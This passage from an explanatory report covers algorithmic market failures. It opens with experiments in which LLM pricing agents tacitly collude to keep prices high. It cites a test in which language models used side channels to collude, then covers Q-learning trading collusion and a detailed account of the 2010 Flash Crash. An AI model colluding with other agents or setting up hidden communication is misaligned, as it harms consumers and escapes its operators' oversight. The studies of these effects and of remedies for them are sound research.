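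The models' written plans offered a clue to the reason. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text affected its prices. They returned to an early point in a finished run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the simulation from there. The model then set higher prices than it had the first time. Concern about price wars is therefore at least part of the cause.

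In 2026 Fish and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The effect was less dependable when Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the instructions that had led to the highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive level.

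Garra also tested three remedies. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging the firms for the damages they could expect to pay if an authority caught them brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller had the largest effect.

In most of these experiments the competing sellers are near-copies, which real competitors seldom are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that identical language models raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase shrank to 10% when one seller valued future profits less than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. Collusion broke down when there were more sellers or when a language model competed against a Q-learning program. It survived when one seller used a larger model than the other, because the two settled into the roles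 of leader and follower.

Fish and colleagues had reported that their results held when firms used different pricing programs or faced different demand. The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because even Keppo and colleagues' uneven pairs charged 7–10% too much. But the near-monopoly profits in the original experiment are probably a worst case.

Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects the model to its market can matter as much as the model. In a set-up like that of Fish and colleagues, the model saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price each period. Prices stayed high, even for identical products. In a cheaper set-up, the model saw a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. Two sellers using this set-up moved towards the competitive price.

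Bichler and colleagues also paired different set-ups. In one pairing, the first model held its price high while the second learned to stay just below it and take most of the customers. The first model occasionally cut its price for a short time to earn some money, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers kept them above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot judge a pricing system from its instructions and model alone. The outcome also depends on the competitor's program, as it did for the two booksellers.

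All these experiments prevent direct communication. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. That would be an agreement rather than tacit collusion, but it suggests that the experiments may understate the problem.

### Programs that trade on private information

The same learning method can produce a form of collusion in financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several speculators who know what an asset is worth and trade with others who do not. If the asset is underpriced, each speculator can profit by buying it, but their buying pushes the price up and reduces the profit for all of them. Collusion here means trading cautiously, because the speculators would earn the most as a group if each bought only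 a little.

Dou and colleagues gave each speculator a Q-learning program, and the programs learned to trade cautiously in two different ways. Which way they learned depended largely on noise, the amount of trading by people whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value.

When noise is low, an unusual price is a sign that someone has traded too aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed near its expected level and to trade aggressively for a time if it moved too far. These periods of aggressive trading work like the punishment in the pricing experiments.

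When noise is high, traders can no longer tell from the price whether anyone has stopped colluding. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders could not sustain collusion by threats in these conditions. The programs earned excess profits anyway, because of a flaw in how they learn. Aggressive trading has very uneven results in a noisy market. After a run of bad luck, the table entry for aggressive trading drops and the program stops trading that way, so it gets no further results that could correct the entry. After a run of good luck, it keeps trading aggressively until the luck evens out or turns bad. Over time, the aggressive strategies disappear. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the low-noise case "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise case "artificial stupidity". At noise levels in between, the programs did not collude.

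The second case complicates the debate about whether high prices come from collusion or a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues argued that firms would soon drop a program that learns badly, so its high prices would not matter much. Dou and colleagues reply that a speculator who upgraded would set off a race that wiped out everyone's profits, so all of them would keep their simple programs. This is not fully convincing, because each speculator would gain from upgrading first. But if bad learning is profitable for everyone who uses it, nobody may notice a problem. Other traders are harmed in similar ways in both cases, because the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information about what assets are worth.

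The speculators and sellers in these studies mostly react to what has just happened. The same three researchers have also studied programs that plan ahead. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) describes this work for a general audience. These programs face investors who follow trends, buying because a price has risen and selling because it has fallen.

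In the simulations, the speculators' programs buy heavily at the same time after good news. The price rises above what the asset is worth, and the trend-followers buy too. The programs then sell to the trend-followers, and the price falls back in what Goldstein calls a "crash-like reversal". The programs can do the same in the opposite direction after bad news.

This is harder to sustain than a high price for petrol. Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that each speculator is tempted to sell early once the price is far too high. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever failed to join in. The programs still managed it without communicating, by using more elaborate versions of the price triggers from the first study. They did so when trend-following was strong, which is also when the resulting swings are largest.

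Goldstein argues that simulations are more reliable for programs than laboratory experiments are for people, because a program does not react to being in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one. Calvano and colleagues warned that their own pricing results could not be applied to financial markets without a new model of supply and demand. Dou and colleagues built one, but in the collusion study they gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this uniformity helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. Nobody has yet checked the results against real trades because, as Goldstein acknowledges, no data show which traders use which algorithms.

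## The 2010 Flash Crash in the futures market

The E-mini's exchange records which account makes each trade, so investigators of the crash of 6 May 2010 could see who bought, who sold and when, though not the code behind most of the orders. Researchers who study trading programs usually lack account-level data. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published a joint report on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary, which follows parts of the crash second by second.

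### From 2:32 to 2:45:33 p.m.

US shares had been falling that day on news of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. The bids in the E-mini order book were worth $2.65 billion, 55% less than early that morning.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

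The same company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, the whole order took about 20 minutes.

HFTs and other short-term traders probably bought the first contracts. Long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought some too. The HFTs built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Because they were constantly buying and selling, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those four minutes. The E-mini's price fell about 3% over the same period. Arbitrageurs who bought E-minis sold matching amounts of shares and ETFs, so the price of SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 ETF, also fell about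 3%.

All this trading raised the market's volume, which the fund's program used to set the pace of its sales. The program therefore sent orders faster, even though long-term investors and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed the contracts it had already sold.

The HFTs then began to buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another, which the joint report calls a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, which may include trades with other traders. This was about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. By 2:45:28, the order book had bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The price had dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, to its low for the day.

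At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the safeguard acts when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then set a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

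The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so. That is around 7,000 a minute while the price was rising, compared with an average of 2,700 a minute while it was falling. The program's pace therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the program accounted for less than half of that. Long-term buyers bought about 50,000, roughly ten times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days, but the selling was about 15 times as large as usual.

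### When selling speeds up on its own volume

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary published the day after the joint report, presents the events as a loop in which the program's sales raised volume and the higher volume sped up the program. A toy model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when such a loop would settle down.

Suppose that other people would trade B contracts a minute if the program did not exist. The program sells S contracts in a minute, and each of them leads to m contracts of trading in total. If an investor buys the contract and keeps it, m is 1. If an HFT buys it and sells it to a second HFT, which sells it to an investor, the same contract has changed hands three times and m is 3. The total volume V is then:

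V = B + mS

In the next minute the program sells 0.09V, which is 0.09B + 0.09mS. Each extra contract it sells now therefore leads it to sell another 0.09m contracts a minute later, so the loop gain is 0.09m. If the gain is below 1, sales settle at:

S = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09m)

This is 0.099B when m is 1 and 0.9B when m is 10. When m is above 11.1, the loop gain is more than 1 and there is no steady rate. In the next table, B is 10,000 and the program starts from zero.

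| Contracts traded for each one sold (m) | Loop gain | Steady sales per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 989 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1,636 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 16 |
| 12 | 1.08 | None | 11 |

When m is 10, the program finishes selling before it reaches its steady rate. The sale is already dangerously fast, although the loop gain is still below 1. The program follows the same rule in every row, and only the rate at which other traders resell what they buy changes. The program's owner cannot know that rate in advance, just as neither bookseller knew the other's multiplier.

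*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (Lehalle, 2013) presents a similar model that explains where the extra volume might come from. In the model, market makers buy most of the futures that the program sells, and hedge by selling shares. Other market makers buy most of those shares and hedge by selling futures, which returns part of the original sale to the futures market as new volume.

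If market makers take a fraction f at each step, one contract leads to f² more after one circuit, f⁴ more after two, and so on. Over many circuits the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f²), which exceeds 11.1 only if market makers take more than 95% at every step. Lehalle describes the growth as explosive with as few as 1.1 circuits a minute, but the paper's simplified formula multiplies sales by only 0.08 for each circuit, so sales would grow without limit only above 12.5 circuits a minute.

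Trading records do not show m directly. A program that meets its 9% target sells about one contract for every 11 that change hands, whether or not its own selling caused the trading. The joint report's account of the feedback is therefore plausible, but the volume figures alone cannot show how strong the feedback was. Kyle, one of the economists who studied the account records, concluded in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that hot-potato trading made the program sell faster and "probably" increased its effect on the price.

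The toy model also treats B and m as fixed, and it has no prices. In a real market, other investors may start selling for their own reasons, as many did that afternoon. A lower price usually attracts buyers who keep what they buy, which reduces m.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) simulates a market in which the price does respond to the pace of selling. The shares are worth about $100, and for each dollar that the price is below that value, value traders buy 80 shares a second, or 4,800 a minute. The price therefore has to fall by about $2.50 to attract buyers for 12,000 shares a minute, and by about $9.20 for 44,000. In the simulation, programs selling at those rates lowered the price by 2.6% and 9.2%, and after the faster program the price recovered within minutes. Spreading the same order over twice the time would roughly halve the fall in such a market. But the simulated value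 traders always buy at the same rate for a given discount, whereas on 6 May many buyers withdrew and then came back.

A 9% target is not unusual for an execution algorithm, and Lehalle notes that 20% is also common. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) found in another simulation that the chance of a crash depended critically on the time between orders and the limit on each order's size as a share of volume. For any given limit, more time between orders could make a crash less likely.

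### What the account records show

Kirilenko and three colleagues used the records to test whether the fastest traders behaved differently during the crash. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report relied partly on an early version of their paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

To count as an HFT or a market maker, an account had to meet three conditions over the previous three days:

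- It traded at least ten contracts on one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- Its position stayed close to that level from minute to minute.

The 16 most active accounts that qualified were the HFTs, and the rest were the market makers. Accounts kept their labels on 6 May, so the comparison still included firms that stopped trading in their usual way during the crash.

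For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with price movements in that second and the previous 20 seconds. They then tested whether this relationship changed while the price was falling on 6 May. The market makers' trading pattern clearly changed. The HFTs' pattern showed no significant change. That does not prove that they behaved exactly as usual, but their total holdings also stayed within the normal range.

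HFTs routinely sold just before the price dropped. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all sales that took waiting bids, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid fell. Such selling probably does little harm when new bids soon replace the old ones, but by 2:45 on 6 May there were hardly any bids left.

Market makers kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause. HFTs sold about 2,000 of theirs shortly before the pause. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, or 8% of the fund's order. Kyle argued that the HFTs' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, although their sales made the fall worse. Most of the contracts that long-term buyers did not take went to other traders, who were probably selling shares to offset them.

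The strongest evidence that the crash was an interaction failure is that HFT programs, as far as the records show, traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, when there was no crash. The market makers did respond differently, but they became more cautious in a falling market, as their owners would want.

### Was the fund's program the trigger?

Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's volume of 5.7 million and that the market normally absorbed such orders easily.

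A day's volume is a poor measure of the size of an order that took 20 minutes. When the sale began, the order was worth about one and a half times all the bids in the order book. Kyle and Obizhaeva make this point more generally in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, which covers five crashes, including this one. They measure time by the pace of each market's trading instead of by the clock, and find that orders that look small can be unusually large for the market.

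Nanex, a market data company, offered a more serious defence of the program, arguing that the fund's orders were all passive, meaning they waited in the order book until a buyer accepted their price. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports Nanex's view that the fund's trades were "practically absent" during the steepest fall. If Nanex were right, orders from someone other than the fund would have used up the waiting bids.

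The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen had trading data from Waddell & Reed itself. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the two economists found that half of the fund's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade at once. This contradicts the claim that the orders were all passive, but it is consistent with a weaker claim that Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, made later. Melin's *Official Flash Crash Report Questioned In New Study* describes Hunsader as arguing that the fund's selling was much more passive than people had thought and that HFTs were more active.

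Nanex thought HFTs had started the crash. It suspected them of "quote stuffing", or sending so many orders that rivals' systems could not keep up. It also thought somebody had coordinated two large sales, one of E-minis at 2:42 and one of ETFs a fraction of a second later. Executives at two stock exchanges told Financial Planning that there was no evidence of quote stuffing and that the delay between the sales was long enough for a trading program to react. The exchanges earn money from HFTs, so they were not neutral, but an arbitrage program would produce the same pattern without any coordination.

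If the fund's orders had been mostly passive, the crash would still be an interaction failure, caused mainly by the HFTs' reactions to one another. A crash caused by quote stuffing would also fit the definition, because the programs would be working as their owners intended, but at least one owner would have meant to harm the others.

In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full order book to the millisecond. They found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data and built a simulation to show how the crash could have happened that way. The simulation has two high-frequency programs and a third participant that represents the rest of the market. When the price falls by two increments in two steps, the programs sell to the third participant at the best bid and then post new orders at lower prices.

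They ran the simulation 100 times for each setting. A crash meant a price change of more than 5% within about a minute. The first column shows how often the third participant, rather than a high-frequency program, had the chance to act:

| Share of turns for everyone else | Crashes with balanced trading | Crashes with extra selling like the fund's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
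| 10% | 80 | 92 |

The extra selling made crashes more common, but the scarcity of other traders had a much larger effect. The design partly guarantees this result, because the fast programs are written to push prices further in whichever direction they are already moving. Still, the result supports the joint report's view that a large order was dangerous mainly because of the state of the market it entered.

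### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In 2015 the US government gave a new explanation when it charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. A large batch of fake sell orders can make other traders think the price is about to fall, and the spoofer can then buy more cheaply.

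Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. One of his programs, described in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), typically placed five large sell orders at different prices above the best offer. Whenever the best offer changed, the program moved its orders, usually within half a second, so that they stayed near the market but were unlikely to trade. He switched the program on about 14 times on 6 May, and while it was running its orders averaged more than 20% of the sell side of the order book. He made at least $12.9 million from spoofing over several years.

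Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that he had admitted to charges that he contributed to the crash. However, the plea agreement says that he placed fake orders that day to mislead other traders, but does not say that those orders caused the crash. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

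Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, did not dispute that Sarao had been spoofing, but argued that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. The E-mini order book did have far more sell orders than usual in the half-hour before the crash, but the excess was at the prices where Sarao's program placed its orders, several levels above the best offer.

To estimate the effect of such orders, they measured how changes in the imbalance at each price level related to price movements over the next five seconds, using data from 34 trading days. An imbalance of about 2,400 contracts, the amount Sarao typically added, at the levels he used was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%). By comparison, the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. When they excluded 6 May from the sample, the estimated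 effect was no longer statistically significant.

Experts working for the government had found that imbalances far from the best price did have significant effects. An average over 34 days may also understate the effect of such orders in a panic. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledged that programs searching the order book for such signals might have stopped buying because of Sarao's orders, and that nobody can rule this out afterwards. But the plea agreement lists several other days when he used the same program, including 4 and 5 May, and the market did not crash then. His orders were therefore not enough to cause a crash by themselves, and the evidence that they were necessary is weak.

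If Sarao's orders did contribute, the crash would be a less clear example of harm that nobody designed. He wanted the price to fall, though presumably not by 5%, and his program depended on deceiving other traders. Preventing that mainly requires detecting fraud. The kind of crash the joint report describes is harder to prevent because it requires no dishonest participant.

### Did the order flow give a warning?

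The economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara suggested in 2011 that trouble had been building for hours before the crash. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders, who tend to trade in the same direction. Easley and colleagues therefore proposed VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading.

VPIN divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. In a block of 50,000 contracts with 30,000 sales and 20,000 purchases, the imbalance is 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.2. VPIN is the average of this imbalance over recent blocks. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Easley and his co-authors found abnormal VPIN levels in the hours before the crash.

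Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it predicted volatility mainly because it was mechanically linked to trading intensity. If so, a high reading may indicate little more than heavy trading, which everyone could already see on 6 May.

If VPIN works, it would help explain why market makers were reluctant to buy, but it does not identify a different trigger. This explanation fits an interaction failure, since each market maker would have been reducing its own risk for a sensible reason.

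### Broken links and late prices

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, give arbitrage a larger role. Arbitrageurs let someone selling E-minis indirectly reach buyers of ETFs and shares. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that the link between the E-mini and SPY had broken about a minute before the pause. They call their evidence "suggestive", and the trading firms that regulators interviewed said they were still buying E-minis and selling shares at that time.

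The largest gaps between the two prices came after the pause, while both were recovering. For about three minutes, SPY cost the equivalent of up to five index points more than the E-mini, and sometimes more, a gap that arbitrageurs should have been able to profit from easily. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. An arbitrageur who buys futures on one exchange and sells ETFs on another has little overall risk, but each position counts towards a limit. If so, limits that protected individual firms also kept some buyers out of the market.

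They also found a problem with the published prices of SPY. Starting at about 2:42:45, some reports of off-exchange trades arrived late, so the price feed jumped back and forth between current and old prices. The highest and lowest prices reported within a quarter-second were more than 50 cents apart 878 times on 6 May, and at most once on any other day they checked.

Trading programs may have stopped buying because they could not tell which price was right. If so, the five-second pause may also have contributed less to the recovery than it appeared to. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, and rose only when the faulty feed also paused. The frantic trading could equally have caused the late reports, and they call this part of their work "preliminary and tenuous". The joint report had examined delays in market data and concluded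 that they were not the main cause.

No firm appears to have broken a rule by reporting late. Firms had 90 seconds to report an off-exchange trade, and the old prices began to carry a warning label almost exactly when the delay reached that limit. The regulator later cut the limit to 30 seconds and then to 10.

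## The 2010 Flash Crash in single stocks

The most extreme share prices of 6 May 2010 came after the futures market had begun to recover. E-mini futures resumed trading at 2:45:33 p.m. and soon began to rise. At 2:55:32, shares in a large Vanguard ETF that tracks the whole US stock market sold for 15 cents each, down from $56.88 at 2 p.m.

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled 20,761 trades because their prices were too far from the market. Only 91 of those trades took place between 2:40 and 2:45 p.m., while the E-mini was plunging, and 11,446 took place in the next five minutes.

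Most shares fell roughly in line with the market. IBM lost about 5% and Intel about 4%. The second crisis hit the 14% of securities that traded at least 10% below their 2:40 price.

### How the buyers left

Arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying E-minis and selling ETFs or shares against them. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a US government study of the same two markets, found that order flow in one is related to order flow in the other only for a short time, and that this link matters most when prices are volatile.

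At about 2:45 p.m., many of the programs that normally bid for shares stopped trading. The firms that ran them had set them to pause after any price move above a certain size, so that staff could check the market before trading resumed. According to the summary of the regulators' final report reproduced by MarketWatch, staff then had to assess whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges might cancel some of the day's trades, and whether their own systems could handle the volume. Some also feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of security had fallen at once.

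Some firms kept bidding but at lower prices, some bid for fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their usual securities.

A firm that pauses trading protects itself but reduces market depth for everyone else, and these pauses can add up quickly. In a hypothetical example, five market makers buy a company's shares and pause after the price has fallen by 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% respectively. Each sale lowers the price by 5% divided by the number of market makers still active, so the drops grow as fewer buyers absorb the same number of shares.

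| Sale | Market makers active | Fall from this sale | Total fall | Who pauses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 1% | The 1% firm |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25% | 2.25% | The 2% firm |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67% | 3.92% | The 3% firm |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5% | 6.42% | The 4% and 5% firms |

With pauses, the four sales lower the price by 6.4% and leave no firm to buy in a fifth sale, whereas without pauses they would have lowered it by 4% and all five firms would still be buying. The most tolerant firm had allowed for a fall of 5%, more than the sales alone would have caused, but it left because the other firms' departures made the price fall further.

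The example also shows why staying in the market is unattractive. If the active firms share each sale equally, a firm that stays buys a fifth of the first sale and half of the fourth, even as the price falls.

The example leaves out bargain hunters and firms that come back after a few minutes, both of which helped end the actual crisis. The withdrawal was also far from total. CFTC and SEC staff obtained figures for the ten largest liquidity providers on each exchange, the firms whose waiting orders other traders accepted most often. As a group, these firms appear to have supplied more shares through their own waiting orders than they took by accepting others' throughout the hour, and they supplied more as volume rose. But the figures combine all securities and omit prices, so they would look the same if the firms had kept trading IBM and abandoned hundreds of smaller stocks.

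### Retail orders and placeholder quotes

Brokers often send small investors' orders to dealers called internalisers, which fill many of them off-exchange by buying the customer's shares or selling shares from their own holdings. On the afternoon of the crash, many internalisers instead sent most or all of these orders to the public exchanges, where bids were already running out. Sal Arnuk, whose trading firm was a persistent critic of modern market structure, said in WatersTechnology's *CFTC-SEC Proposals Restrict Internalization* that internalisers had "flooded" the public market.

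Trading records fit this account. *The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* (Boulton, Braga-Alves and Kulchania, 2014) examines 29 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) whose shares had cancelled trades on other exchanges. The NYSE's share of trades in these companies rose from 23.2% on 5 May to 28.5% on 6 May. Most of the volume it gained came from off-exchange trading, which includes the internalisers. However, the shift lasted several days after the crash, so the internalisers' retreat that afternoon cannot fully explain it.

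Many of the redirected orders were stop-loss orders, which sell at the best bid once triggered. In some securities, the best bid was now a penny.

Those penny bids were stub quotes, placeholders that nobody expected to trade on. Exchange rules required registered market makers to quote prices for both buying and selling throughout the day, but did not require the prices to be realistic. A firm that wanted to stop trading could comply by offering to buy at $0.01 and sell at $100,000. Some exchanges posted such quotes automatically for firms. On a normal day the quotes did no harm, because hundreds of better bids would be filled first.

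Bids for shares of Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in the seven seconds before 2:47:54 p.m. During at least one second, some sellers received a penny a share while some buyers paid more than $30. Any market maker still active could have bought from those sellers and sold to those buyers at a large profit. The price returned to normal within seconds.

Buy orders were matched with placeholder sell quotes set at extremely high prices. At 2:57:08 p.m., shares in the auction house Sotheby's, which had traded at about $32 earlier in the afternoon, sold for $99,999.9999.

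Short sales, in which a trader sells shares they have borrowed or have yet to obtain, made up about 70% of the sales at five cents or less between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the following five minutes. Frightened small investors were therefore not the only ones selling for pennies. Nobody would deliberately bet on a further fall from one cent, so these orders probably came from programs that did not check the price they were about to accept.

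### The cancelled trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00, about 2 billion shares changed hands for more than $56 billion, and over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all of these trades, which covered 5.6 million shares worth about $212 million at their 2:40 prices.

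Exchanges set the 60% threshold for cancelling trades only after the event, and it was arbitrary. The usual threshold is 10–20% when an error affects one or a few securities. Procter & Gamble's shares fell from over $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes and were back above $60 about a minute later. Because that 36% fall was short of the 60% threshold, anyone who sold at the bottom had to accept the loss.

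Cancellation can also drive away the buyers that a falling market needs. Suppose a share worth $40 drops to $15, and a trader buys 1,000 and resells them at $30 as the price recovers, for a profit of $15,000. The exchange cancels the purchase because it was 62.5% below the earlier price, but lets the sale stand because it was only 25% below. The trader now owes 1,000 shares that it does not have. It has to buy them at $40 after selling them at $30, which turns the $15,000 profit into a $10,000 loss.

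Staff weighed this risk, among others, while their programs were paused, without knowing which trades would be cancelled. The cancellation rule was meant to undo the damage from a lack of buyers, but it also gave buyers a reason to stay out of the market.

Cancelling the trades may not have undone all of the harm. Boulton and colleagues compared their 29 stocks with similar ones that had no cancelled trades. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the 29 lost an average of 1.77% over the day of the crash and the day after, while the comparison group showed no significant loss. Perhaps investors took the penny trades as a sign that few people wanted the shares. The result is not conclusive, because the sample included only 29 companies and there was bad news from Europe on both days.

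### Which securities fell furthest

ETFs fared much worse than ordinary shares. Trades were cancelled in 227 of the 838 ETFs, and those 227 made up about 70% of all affected securities. Only 12 companies in the S&P 500 were affected, and none of the 30 in the Dow Jones index.

A likely reason for this is that an ETF's market maker values the fund from the prices of the shares it holds, and limits its risk by trading those shares. When those prices are in doubt, the market maker can do neither. Bond ETFs, whose holdings had not crashed, were mostly unaffected. Small size does not explain the pattern, because the smallest quarter of ETFs had a lower rate of cancelled trades than the rest, at 16% against 31%.

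Another possible reason is that at 2:37 Nasdaq stopped forwarding orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, under a rule that allows this when another exchange is slow to respond. But brokers could still send orders to Arca directly, so it is unclear how much difference this made.

The economist Ananth Madhavan (2012) measured fragmentation, the splitting of trading in one security among many venues, and found that it was important in explaining the extreme price moves. Fragmentation may have contributed by thinning out each order book, an explanation that Boulton and colleagues describe as Madhavan's conjecture. If four exchanges share 1,200 waiting bids equally, an order that reaches only one of them can use up its 300 and then trade at the placeholder bid, while 900 better bids wait on the other exchanges. This statistical link cannot prove that fragmentation caused the falls, because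 heavily fragmented securities may differ from others in ways that also matter in a panic.

Fragmentation should do little harm while arbitrageurs and order-routing programs keep the venues connected. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the broken link between the E-mini and SPY, found the same problem in single stocks. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes how they compared prices for the same share on different exchanges and used a standard statistical method to flag abnormally large gaps. In the 31 S&P 500 stocks that crashed hardest, the gaps became abnormally large just seconds before the price collapsed. 3M's price on the BATS exchange drifted away from its price on other exchanges just before the share began to fall from about $82 to $68.

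The order in which stocks fell also fits this explanation. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the stocks whose prices separated first were the first to crash. The two economists also estimated how much the broken link cost the fund that was selling E-minis to reduce risk. The fund made most of its sales after the breakdown, when futures were much cheaper than the matching ETF, and lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result, or 2–6% of the order's value.

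Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence warrants caution. Price gaps between exchanges may be an early symptom of a crash rather than a cause, since a fast-moving price will reach some venues before others. They also examined only one crash, which cannot show how often the same gaps appear without a crash following. Late data could create false gaps too. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the NYSE's public quotes in 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or worse. Those delays cannot easily explain the 3M case, where the price that strayed was on BATS.

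The NYSE also had its own pause, which switched a share from automatic trading to a slower auction run by people when its price moved too far. Between 2:30 and 3:00, this happened in about 1,000 securities. None of the cancelled trades took place on the NYSE. Critics suspected that its slowdown pushed sellers on to exchanges with fewer bids. This would be the same problem as with the five market makers, but between exchanges instead of firms. The slowdown can't have been the main cause, because nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE.

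### Were the firms right to pause?

Angel (2014), in *When Finance Meets Physics*, reports that the high-frequency firms that withdrew felt it was only prudent to stop trading once they doubted their data, because they had thin profit margins and depended on accurate, timely prices. The late NYSE quotes support this account, although the firms had an interest in giving a respectable reason. Firms that paid for the exchange's private feeds had good prices, since those feeds were only 0.008 seconds behind on average. But they would also have seen that the public prices disagreed with the private ones, which was a reason to doubt the data.

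The defence is convincing for each individual firm. No firm could have saved the market by staying, and one that tried would have bought many shares from those leaving. The pauses worked as designed and the penny quotes complied with the rules, so this part of the crash was mostly an interaction failure. The late quotes are an exception, because a price feed running 20 seconds behind has itself failed.

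A market maker that reaches its limit could reduce its buying instead of stopping. If each of the five market makers had halved its buying at that point, the four sales would have lowered the price by 4.8%, and all five would still have been buying when the next sale came. But a firm that makes this change alone takes on more risk while the benefit goes mainly to others, so firms are unlikely to do it unless a rule requires it of all of them.

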